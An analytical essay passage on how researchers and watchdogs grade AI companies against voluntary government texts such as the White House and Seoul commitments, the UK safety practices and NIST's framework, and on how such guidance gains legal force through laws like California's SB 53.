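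The government texts give raters little guidance on what counts as evidence. When Barrett and colleagues found too little information about a practice, they rated it "unclear". Wang and colleagues gave a 0 in the same situation, even though only one of the eight pledges committed companies to reporting publicly. A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it would look the same as one that broke it. The raters also disagreed with some companies about what the promises meant. Meta said it had met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

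The choice of weights can change the ranking. With one point for each indicator, Google scored 76.7% on the White House pledges and Microsoft 73.3%. Wang and colleagues also average each company's scores across the eight pledges, which puts Microsoft ahead by 74% to 72%. The pledge on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has only two indicators, each counting for 3.3% of the total under the first method and 6.3% under the second. Microsoft met both and Google met one. The White House did not say whether its pledges were equally important, so raters can't use its text to decide which company did better.

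### How much the text still constrains the rater

Defenders of the method can reply that these choices are narrower than those of someone who writes a rubric from scratch, and easier for others to inspect. Porter supports both sides of this argument. He writes that accountants' routine calculations conceal many "surreptitious acts of judgment", but also that rule-following is "always a matter of degree", which suggests that a rule can limit discretion without eliminating it.

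The reply is strongest for the selection of items. Anyone can compare the Stanford rubric with the Parliament's draft, find the ten requirements the team left out, and ask whether the omissions made the developers look better. A team that writes its own rubric may reject just as many criteria, but readers won't know which ones unless the team publishes them.

Transparency is a weaker reason to use government documents for decisions about evidence and weights. Readers can inspect those decisions because the raters published them, which a rater can do wherever its criteria come from. Wang and colleagues released a justification and references for all 480 scores, and SaferAI was just as open about scores on criteria it had written itself.

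Raters can also agree with each other without reading a law as its regulator would. In the Stanford study, the two lead authors scored every developer separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is substantial, but both scorers had helped to write the scales. Their agreement shows that they understood their own rubric in much the same way, but not whether a European regulator would have read the Act as they did.

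Raters have more freedom in choosing the document than in any other decision. By November 2023 a rater could have picked NIST's framework, the White House pledges, the UK guidance, the G7 code or the draft AI Act, and no rule required a particular one. A rater who wants to show that this choice didn't determine the result could score the same companies against a second document and publish both rankings.

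## Does it matter that companies signed the document?

When a company gets a poor grade for following government guidance, it can reply that it never agreed to follow it. Meta had a good case for saying this about the UK practices, some of which didn't suit its open models. A company that signed the White House or Seoul commitments can't say this about them, which makes signed pledges attractive to raters.

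### The argument from consent

No law required any company to sign, so a company that thought a pledge unreasonable could have refused it or asked for different wording. A company that signed told governments and the public that it accepted the standard, and it received some goodwill in return. If a rater later finds that it fell short, the company can't fairly complain that the standard was too high.

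President Biden called the White House pledges "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The law firm DWT wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges provided "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived.

Raters mostly leave this argument implicit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, came close to stating it when its program manager warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep.

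A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how signing changes the debate. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made the model available in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later. The company responded that it was fulfilling the commitments, not that they were unreasonable, and said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models. The two sides were so arguing about what Google had promised. The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, a question the Seoul text had left open.

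Signing also changes what a grade measures. A grade based on guidance measures how close a company comes to what officials considered good practice, while a grade based on a pledge measures whether the company kept its word. A company that made undemanding promises could keep them all and still be reckless.

### What the companies promised the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight pledges that seven companies accepted that July. The table lists each pledge, the number of indicators Wang and colleagues took from it, and the average score of the 16 companies.

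| Pledge | Indicators | Average score | Did companies promise to publish anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | Yes, their procedures |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | No |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | No |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | No |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | No |
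| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | Yes |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | No |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No |

In the July text, the companies' promises about particular models covered only ones that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one had to surpass, so on the day of signing the promises didn't apply to any model that the public could use. This limit mattered less by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship was o1. The other promises, such as the one to advance privacy, had no such limit.

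The eight companies that joined in September made a slightly different promise from the earlier signatories, because they signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Its promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. The new text also recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. It kept the list of dangers to test for, but applied it only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes support the view that companies weren't simply handed a text.

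### How the 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents up to the end of 2024, such as model cards, safety frameworks and bug bounty pages. They ran an automated search for every combination of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

Two of the four researchers scored all 480 items separately, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 75.6% of the items at first, and the whole team discussed the rest.

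OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The mean was 53.3%. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, so none could show that it had kept every promise.

The highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The members, including Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the ten other companies. Membership in effect earned a company two points for sharing information, which few non-members got, but those points account for only about five of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

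The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the September signatories. Wang and colleagues doubt that a two-month head start explains this, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suggest that the pledges suited the first group's business better. This seems right to me, and it would explain why Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest against the UK guidance, which nobody had signed. Since every company in the White House study was a signatory, we can't tell from its scores whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

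Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir, a software company that didn't develop frontier models as far as the researchers knew, is scored in two ways. It gets 0% in the summary, along with ten other companies, but all three points by default in the detailed tables. The other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, and Palantir's three raise the average to 22.9%. The lower figure better describes what companies documented, because Palantir hadn't documented anything about protecting weights.

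### What a zero means

A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it got a 0, which looks unfair because most of the pledges didn't require publication. The red-teaming pledge included a promise to disclose testing and safety procedures, but it and the public reporting pledge account for only 10 of the 30 indicators.

Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises with a great deal of publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that each of the three indicators on protecting weights was met by at least one company. Anthropic mentioned a program for detecting insider threats, for example, and OpenAI described how it controls access. Other companies could probably disclose as much without helping attackers.

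The reply is a good reason to want companies to publish more, but it doesn't turn silence into a breach. How much a zero reveals depends on the promise:

- A bounty for reporting flaws can't attract many reports if hardly anyone knows about it. Half the companies scored 0 on this pledge, and most of them probably had no public bounty that covered their AI systems.
- A company that protects its weights well may have security reasons to say little about it, so a zero there is weak evidence.
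- On public reporting, silence is itself a failure to do what the company promised.

The pledge on public reporting is therefore the fairest to judge from public documents. Anthropic met all seven of the pledge's indicators, while Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia met six. OpenAI, the overall leader, met five.

Some pledges also made little sense for some signatories. Scale AI tests other developers' models before release, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because it didn't describe any such testing of its own product, Donovan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that governments write different pledges for companies with different roles.

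Because each company knew its own business when it signed, a rater can defend holding it to the document's wording, but not to a stricter standard. The researchers gave the point for covering all the risks only if a company showed that it tested for every danger on the White House's list, including models that copy themselves. Adobe got a 0 on this test, which it had not agreed to. The September text it signed called for attention only to the relevant dangers, and Adobe's flagship model generated images.

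The grade also depends on promises that have little to do with safety. Anthropic scored 0% on its pledge to use AI to address society's greatest challenges because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it supported suitable research or education. That score is a legitimate test of whether Anthropic kept its word, but not of how safely it develops AI. Without the three indicators for that pledge, Anthropic would have 24 of 27 points (89%) and OpenAI 23 (85%), reversing their order at the top.

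### Sending the companies a test report

A rater can check some promises without relying on what a company has written. In February 2024 a researcher working in a personal capacity tested the 15 companies that had signed the White House pledges by then. The researcher examined how each company received reports of security holes and of model problems, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, then sent test reports to see whether the process worked. Each company received a score out of 20.

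The White House study has two indicators on outside reporting. The researcher scored Google DeepMind separately from Google and gave it 18.

| Company | Test reports, out of 20 (February 2024) | Wang and colleagues, out of 2 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 2 |
| Inflection | 16 | 1 |
| Meta | 14 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 2 |
| Cohere | 12 | 0 |
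| OpenAI | 12 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0 |
| Adobe | 6 | 1 |
| Amazon | 6 | 1 |
| IBM | 5 | 0 |
| Palantir | 5 | 0 |
| Scale AI | 4 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0 |

The test wasn't demanding. A company would have scored 17 for listing an email address and answering messages, and only Google, Nvidia and Microsoft did better. The companies did worse on problems with models than on ordinary security holes, which they had years of practice handling. They knew how to make themselves reachable, since the researcher found an email address for every company's press office within minutes.

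The two sets of scores roughly agree. The three companies with full marks from Wang and colleagues averaged 14 in the test, and the seven with none averaged 8. Nvidia stands out as an exception. It had an unusually clear way to report problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that it rewarded people for doing so, and the pledge was about rewards. Nvidia seems to have achieved much of the pledge's purpose without doing what the pledge said. OpenAI offered bounties, but in February it did worse than Nvidia when someone sent a report.

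A test like this is better evidence of a company's conduct than the company's own description, but it covers only how the company handled a few messages in one month. Most of the pledges also can't be tested this way. For example, sending a company a message won't reveal whether its model weights are secure.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) said that outsiders lacked legal protection and that many therefore didn't report the flaws they found. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reported that companies differed widely in whether they recognised vulnerabilities specific to AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies how their safeguards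 could be defeated.

### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, which removes the main difficulty with grading the White House pledges. If a company published no framework by then, a rater can tell that it broke its promise without guessing what it may be doing in private.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments arranged the text in eight paragraphs under three outcomes:

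- **Managing risk.** Companies assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay within them. In the extreme, they won't develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.
- **Accountability.** Companies assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do this.
- **Transparency.** Companies tell the public how they are carrying out these promises, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks.

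The transparency promise has an exception for information whose disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The signatories decide for themselves when the exception applies.

The simplest tracker records which companies have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to twelve frameworks and names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones. The two counts agree if IBM and Samsung are included among the failures, so even a yes-or-no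 record of publication depends on what qualifies as a framework.

Two of the six, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed only three days before the deadline the Midas Project used. They signed on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). Nvidia and Magic both appear on METR's list of published frameworks.

METR lists companies' policies without endorsing them, whereas the Midas Project graded them. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker covered the original 16 signatories, and in February 2025 the project found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. Midas counted Meta among the ten, although METR lists a framework from Meta, so a company can publish a framework and still be graded as falling short on its content.

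Midas also criticised the thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete. The complaint about vagueness has some basis in the promise itself. The signatories agreed to give specific examples of intolerable risk, and a note to the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A threshold too vague to check does not meet that condition.

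The companies still kept a good deal of freedom, because they set their own thresholds and may change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company that loosens its framework, as several have since done, may therefore still comply with the wording it signed.

Companies also have some say in which models count. The text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Nolan reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it wouldn't publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", noting that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This is a defensible reading of such a definition, but it lets a company release a widely used model outside the commitments once anyone has a stronger one.

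### Companies that never signed

A rater cannot use the consent argument against a company that did not sign. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The White House study leaves out all three because none had signed the White House pledges. xAI and Mistral did sign the Seoul commitments, so a tracker can hold them to those, but DeepSeek signed neither.

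Scoring companies on their pledges can make signing look like a mistake. Apple made eight promises and received a published score of 13.3%, while DeepSeek made none and has no score. A company that expects to be scored this way has some reason to make no pledges, or to insist on vaguer ones.

Raters can handle companies that refused to sign a pledge in two ways. They can count the refusal against a company, as the Future of Life Institute's panelists may do when they consider who signed the Seoul commitments. Or they can apply the pledge's text to every company. That would hold DeepSeek and Anthropic to the same standard, but DeepSeek could object that the standard was unfair, and the rater would have to defend it on its merits.

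## How does voluntary guidance come to be treated as a requirement?

Hardening is the process by which voluntary guidance gains practical or legal force, even if its text doesn't change. It happens when raters, legislators and courts attach consequences to guidance that originally had none. A company breaks no law by ignoring the UK's *Emerging processes* or not signing the White House pledges, but ignoring such texts can earn it a bad grade. In California it must also tell the public how it deals with outside standards, and in Texas it may lose a legal defence that more careful competitors can use.

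### What makes a rule hard or soft

Researchers who study international agreements often place rules on a scale from soft to hard, using three measures. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it tells them what to do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule, settle disputes and perhaps add to it. A rule can be high on one measure and low on another. For example, a binding promise to "cooperate" is high on obligation but very low on precision.

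Governments often have good reasons to choose soft rules. Such rules are easier to agree on, leave the parties more control, and are safer when nobody knows yet which measures will work. The UK government faced that uncertainty in 2023, when it wrote that AI was progressing very quickly and that safety practices were still evolving.

On this scale, the UK guidance has almost no obligation or delegation, and its precision varies from one practice to the next. A rater can increase precision and delegation without the government's help. It makes the guidance more precise by dividing it into items and deciding what earns a score of 2, and it acts as the interpreter by publishing the scores, although nobody appointed it to do so. It can't create a legal obligation, but it can add to the social pressure on a company.

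### How social pressure builds

Social pressure can be strong even where nobody enforces a rule. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) examines how norms spread between countries, and defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It describes three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt the norm. If enough states do, the norm passes a tipping point and others follow, partly to conform and partly to look legitimate. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

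Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point. The campaign began at Seneca Falls in 1848, and only 20 countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, but another 48 did so in the next two decades. Support for the ban on land mines spread much faster, from about 60 countries in May 1997 to 124 in December. In both cases the tipping point came when roughly a third of all countries had accepted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink think it rarely comes earlier, but they acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping happens, and that many norms never reach that point.

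The theory is about states, so applying it to AI companies is only an analogy, but parts of it fit quite well. The number of companies with a published safety framework rose from four in 2024 to twelve by December 2025, after governments had collected promises at Seoul. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that we can tell a norm exists when people justify departing from it, as when the United States felt compelled to explain why it still needed land mines in Korea. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model looks like the same kind of evidence.

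However, a norm of publishing frameworks has spread among companies, but a norm of following the 42 practices in the UK guidance has not. Companies also do not yet take their frameworks' contents for granted, since four of the largest have weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm usually has to become part of specific rules or organisations before it spreads widely, because this settles what counts as a violation. A rubric can partly settle this for a government text, as happened with the UK guidance.

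### How a menu became best practice

Three groups of researchers cited the UK guidance within a year of its publication, and each later group also cited the earlier ones. Their descriptions of the guidance differ a good deal from the government's own.

Besides calling the document a potential menu, the UK government wrote that it was "for information only" and that companies should take legal advice before adopting any safety policy. But the practices have headings in the imperative, such as "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'", while much of the hedging ("could", "may") is in the paragraphs below them. A reader who copies only the headings gets 42 instructions. The government also declined to suggest any particular combination of policies, but it wrote "we suggest" about two processes that went beyond what companies had already promised.

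Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored companies against the headings, which they treated as settled best practice. They left out the general disclaimer but quoted the government's caveat about open models at length when they discussed Meta's score. They concluded that the results showed "the need for regulation to ensure best practices", and suggested that the government tighten its vaguer practices in future editions. Within days of the document's release, researchers were using it to argue for legislation, although the government had not wanted anyone to read it as policy.

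In March 2024 IAPS wrote that it was "building on" this review, and it adopted the finding that Anthropic did best on capability scaling. It called the items "best practices" and "sub-recommendations", and its summary lists them under the heading "DSIT-recommended practice", after the British department that published them. IAPS said it was relying on its own interpretation of the guidance, but it didn't attach the government's disclaimer to any of these labels. It also wanted firmer rules, and proposed that the department, NIST or the industry's Frontier Model Forum eventually set standard risk thresholds for every company.

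Alaga and colleagues cited the guidance, the Leverhulme review and the IAPS study in their GovAI rubric of September 2024, but only as related work. They wrote that the British department had "proposed" its practices, which is closer to the government's own description, and they didn't score anyone against those practices. They also warned that a credible framework need not follow existing best practices, because the ideal one might forbid training any frontier model until somebody could formally verify that it was safe.

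| Work | Role of the UK guidance | What it calls the practices | Does the disclaimer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme review, October 2023 | Yardstick, treated as settled best practice | "Best practice policies" | No, apart from the caveat on open models |
| IAPS study, March 2024 | Yardstick, treated as authoritative | "Best practices", "sub-recommendations" | Not where it describes the practices |
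| GovAI rubric, September 2024 | Background | Practices the department "proposed" | Not repeated, but "proposed" keeps some of its meaning |

The Leverhulme review and the IAPS study thus made the guidance sound firmer than the original, and the GovAI rubric made it sound softer again. The change seems to depend on what the authors needed the text for. The AI Standards Hub (2023), which lists standards and guidance in an online catalogue, kept the sentence inviting companies to "consider" the document as they saw fit. A catalogue has no reason to drop that sentence, but a rater does, because it would have little to report if it tested only whether companies had considered each practice.

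Only part of this chain shows one work influencing the next. The influence is clear for IAPS, which says it wanted to take a more detailed look than the Leverhulme team could. GovAI's citations show only that its team knew the earlier work. One co-author, Jonas Schuett, had commented on the Leverhulme review before it was published, so the connection was close, but the rubric uses a quite different method. Likewise, the remark that the rubric's three categories "correspond roughly" to the outcomes in the Seoul commitments describes a resemblance and doesn't show that the categories came from Seoul.

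A definition provides better evidence of influence. The UK guidance already contained the Seoul phrase about models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in" the most advanced ones, and Alaga and colleagues repeat it in their rubric, citing Seoul. The UK government helped issue both official texts, so it probably reused its own wording. Wording from the guidance did therefore reach a later rubric, but through another government document rather than the two reviews.

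### Laws that refer to outside standards

Unlike raters, legislatures can create legal obligations. Several have done so by attaching a legal consequence to a company's decision about whether to follow a standard, while leaving the standard itself voluntary.

Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations*, compares how American states have done this. The table adds the European Union's arrangement.

| Law | What the company does about outside standards | Legal consequence |
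|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishes how it approaches them | Penalties for not publishing, or for breaking its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishes how it "handles" them | A duty to disclose |
| Texas's AI governance act | May comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one | A defence if it complies |
| Colorado's AI Act, as first passed | Had to align its risk management with a recognised framework if it deployed AI | A duty, plus a defence for those that complied |
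| EU AI Act | May sign and follow the Code of Practice | An easier way to show compliance |

California's law is the most relevant to safety frameworks. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The digest names no particular standard, and a company can apparently satisfy this part of the law by explaining that it follows very few standards.

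A company that fails to comply with its own written framework is liable for up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). If a developer writes in its framework that it will follow NIST's guidance on testing, that guidance becomes enforceable against the developer, though it remains voluntary for everyone else. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their use of standards cautiously, and a rater that rewards firm commitments is asking them to accept more legal risk than it did before 2026.

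These rules cover few companies. The full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Developers that meet only the computing threshold must publish a more limited report.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar disclosure rule and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two of the Illinois bills that Fryc lists, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would have gone further by requiring developers to implement outside standards, not just describe their approach to them. In July 2026 Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors need criteria, so these audits could create more demand for detailed standards than a disclosure rule does.

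The EU's code has a stronger legal basis than the UK guidance because it is tied to duties under the AI Act, which bind even companies that don't sign the code. Regulators are likely to judge those companies against the code too, by asking whether their alternative achieves as much.

Texas gives companies an incentive to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under the Texas act, compliance is an affirmative defence, which protects a defendant who can prove it even if the accusation is otherwise correct. The framework is still optional, but a company that ignores it gives up this defence. The idea comes from cybersecurity. A 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if they keep a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The first three of the six frameworks it lists are NIST publications, according to *NIST's Software Un-Standards*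 (Choi, 2025).

The shift from voluntary guidance to requirement can also reverse. Colorado was the first state to write frameworks like NIST's into a general AI law, both as a duty and as a defence, but the state's AI policy working group later proposed a revision of the act that leaves them out. Montana has kept to a narrow rule that requires organisations using AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

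### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Guidance can affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The law rarely defines reasonable care for a particular industry, so courts look at what other companies do and what official bodies advise.

On the day NIST released its AI framework, BigDATAwire (2023) reported that Burt, a lawyer who had co-founded the firm BNH.ai, liked that the framework was voluntary but added, "I think it's going to set the standard of care."

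Fryc argues that voluntary guidance is now coming to be treated as a requirement, and cites older rulings to show how. In a 2000 South Carolina case involving a school district, the court considered industry standards and customs "often highly probative" of the standard of care. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines were admissible but "not conclusive". By that reasoning, stating that a document is only advisory would not make it inadmissible, though it might persuade a jury to give the document less weight.

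Standards can also matter in product liability claims, where a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits over chatbots have made such claims. Most states let the parties use industry standards as evidence of whether a product was defective or had adequate warnings. Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct. But Fryc gives examples of manufacturers that met industry standards and still faced punitive damages, including one that had resisted safer designs to save money and another that didn't warn of a remaining danger it knew about.

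Fryc goes too far in writing that courts "are already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care for AI. The rulings cited show courts accepting standards and guidelines in general as evidence, but none shows a court applying NIST's AI framework. A litigant could cite the framework as evidence of the standard of care, and lawyers have good reason to expect that someone will.

If that happens, comparisons of companies could become useful evidence because they record what is customary. For instance, a plaintiff suing one of the three companies whose frameworks lacked capability thresholds could cite METR's comparison to argue that thresholds were normal practice. The company could reply that publishing a threshold does not by itself make a model safer.

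### Is NIST's framework too loose to be a standard?

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks lawmakers and commentators have misunderstood what NIST is offering. A standard of care has to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Organisations using NIST's frameworks study their own risks and choose their own precautions, so "wrong answers are vanishingly rare", and a company can usually adopt a framework by documenting what it already does.

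The AI framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A court would most need the measuring step, but NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST also says the framework is not a checklist, and it had not yet evaluated how well the framework works. Choi sees more promise in the benchmarks, test methods and auditing tools that NIST said it was seeking to develop, if it completes them.

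Choi concludes that NIST avoids firm rules because it has tried them. In 1965 Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal standards for data processing. Over the following decade it spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work on standards and guidelines, and published 27 standards. Most covered simple things such as magnetic tape, or codes for states and counties. It issued another 97 in the decade after that, on subjects including encryption and programming languages. But it couldn't find much agreement on what makes software good, and the cost of complying with federal software standards helped turn Washington against the effort. Hardly any of the standards are still in force. Choi also concludes that another agency would run into the same lack of expert consensus.

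This argument is strongest against laws like those in Texas and Ohio. If almost any company can say it follows the framework, a defence based on it may protect careless companies along with careful ones. The argument is weaker against using the framework as one piece of evidence in a negligence case, where both sides can call experts to argue about what the defendant should have done. Choi is sceptical of that use as well. Choi finds no clear evidence that companies that ignore the framework altogether have worse outcomes, which weakens the case for treating it as a minimum standard.

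Other legal scholars are more optimistic, at least about cybersecurity. Choi cites William McGeveran, who sees broad agreement among security experts on the core of a company's duty to protect data. AI safety is a younger field, so its experts probably agree less.

A rater can supply some of the missing precision, as Barrett and colleagues did with their nine minimum practices. A court could apply a list like that more easily than the framework itself. But the judge would then be relying on a Berkeley team's opinion of what NIST's advice requires, and a defendant could fairly object that NIST never stated those requirements.

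The UK guidance is more specific in places, notably on risk thresholds, so Choi's objection applies to it less. Its weakness in court would be that the British government described many of the practices as ideas still under consideration, so an American company could reasonably doubt that they represent an industry consensus.

### What grading added to the laws

The best evidence on whether grading helped produce legislation comes from California, where the bill's sponsors explained where its provisions came from. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that some of the contents the bill requires in a framework "directly mirror" the report of an expert group the governor had set up. Others mirror parts of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score AI developers on how much they disclose.

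That is a real contribution from a grading exercise, although the letter is weak evidence in some respects. It was written to campaign for the bill, which was a reason to stress the bill's academic credentials. It also describes an earlier draft, under which companies would have reported incidents to the attorney general instead of the state's emergency office. The index itself counts somewhat against the idea that grades get their influence from borrowed criteria, because Stanford's researchers chose its indicators themselves.

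Raters also lobbied for the bill. Its list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch, along with more than 40 other organisations, including the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party and the University of California. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0, and the Assembly passed the final one by 45 to 7. Given these majorities, the raters' support is unlikely to have decided the outcome.

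The strongest reason to think California would have legislated anyway is that its legislature had already passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and third-party audits. It would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened the expert group, whose June 2025 report led to the narrower SB 53. The veto explains what the new law contains much better than any company's grade does.

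Companies' voluntary actions probably mattered more than their scores. The sponsors told legislators that the bill was in line with existing commitments, and that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They could argue this because companies had published frameworks, many of them after promising to at Seoul. Graders may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to those frameworks, but the sponsors' case doesn't depend on that.

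The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and Fryc found bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that repeated or extended its approach. This looks like the imitation that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, with legislatures learning from each other rather than from raters.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other documents of over a dozen companies for passages that matched the code's safety and security measures. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. It did not grade the companies or make any claim about legal compliance. But it gives regulators evidence of existing practice, and Stelling and colleagues argue that such precedent makes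 it harder for a company to call a measure impractical. The paper can't show whether the code's drafters would have kept those measures without the mapping.

Raters have used the UK guidance more directly than almost any other government text, yet none of the American laws that Fryc describes refers to it. NIST's framework has gained much more legal force, although raters have seldom used it to compare frontier companies. Congress and several presidents gave NIST its role in setting standards, and legislators already knew its frameworks from cybersecurity, so they had little need for raters to recommend them.

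The laws now also influence, in turn, the people who assess companies. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison sets the companies' policies beside relevant parts of the EU code and SB 53, neither of which existed when METR published the first edition in August 2024. A rater starting today can take criteria from these texts, and a company that does badly on them risks legal consequences as well as damage to its reputation.

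## Which weaknesses of the document pass into the grade?

A rater who takes criteria from a government text also inherits whatever is unclear, missing or out of date in it. Readers can't see these weaknesses in a percentage score, because a point earned on a vague criterion looks the same as a point on a precise one.

### Wording that almost any company can satisfy

All six companies in the Leverhulme review met the UK practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the wording was too broad, though all six companies may simply do safety research. The text below the heading supports the reviewers' suspicion. The UK government lists ten kinds of research there, from explaining how models work to preventing crime, and sets no minimum amount. A company with one paper on false outputs could arguably claim the same 2 points as one with a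 large safety team.

The White House pledges contain nearly the same phrase, "advancing AI safety research", and Wang and colleagues found that 12 of the 16 signatories met that commitment. Scale AI got the point for a benchmark on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Adobe didn't get it, because the researchers didn't count its fairness work as safety research. But bias and discrimination is one of the UK government's ten topics, so the same work would probably have counted in the Leverhulme review. Both teams read their texts correctly, but the White House never defined safety research, so Wang and colleagues had to define it themselves.

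The researchers also had to decide how demanding each criterion should be. Four of their indicators come from a single sentence in the pledges, but the pass rates differ widely. Twelve companies got the point for safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for advancing privacy, but only Google and Inflection got it for empowering trust and safety teams. For that point, the researchers wanted evidence that a company had such a team and had given it adequate resources or authority. The White House had not explicitly asked for either. Fewer companies would probably have passed on safety research if that test had been equally strict.

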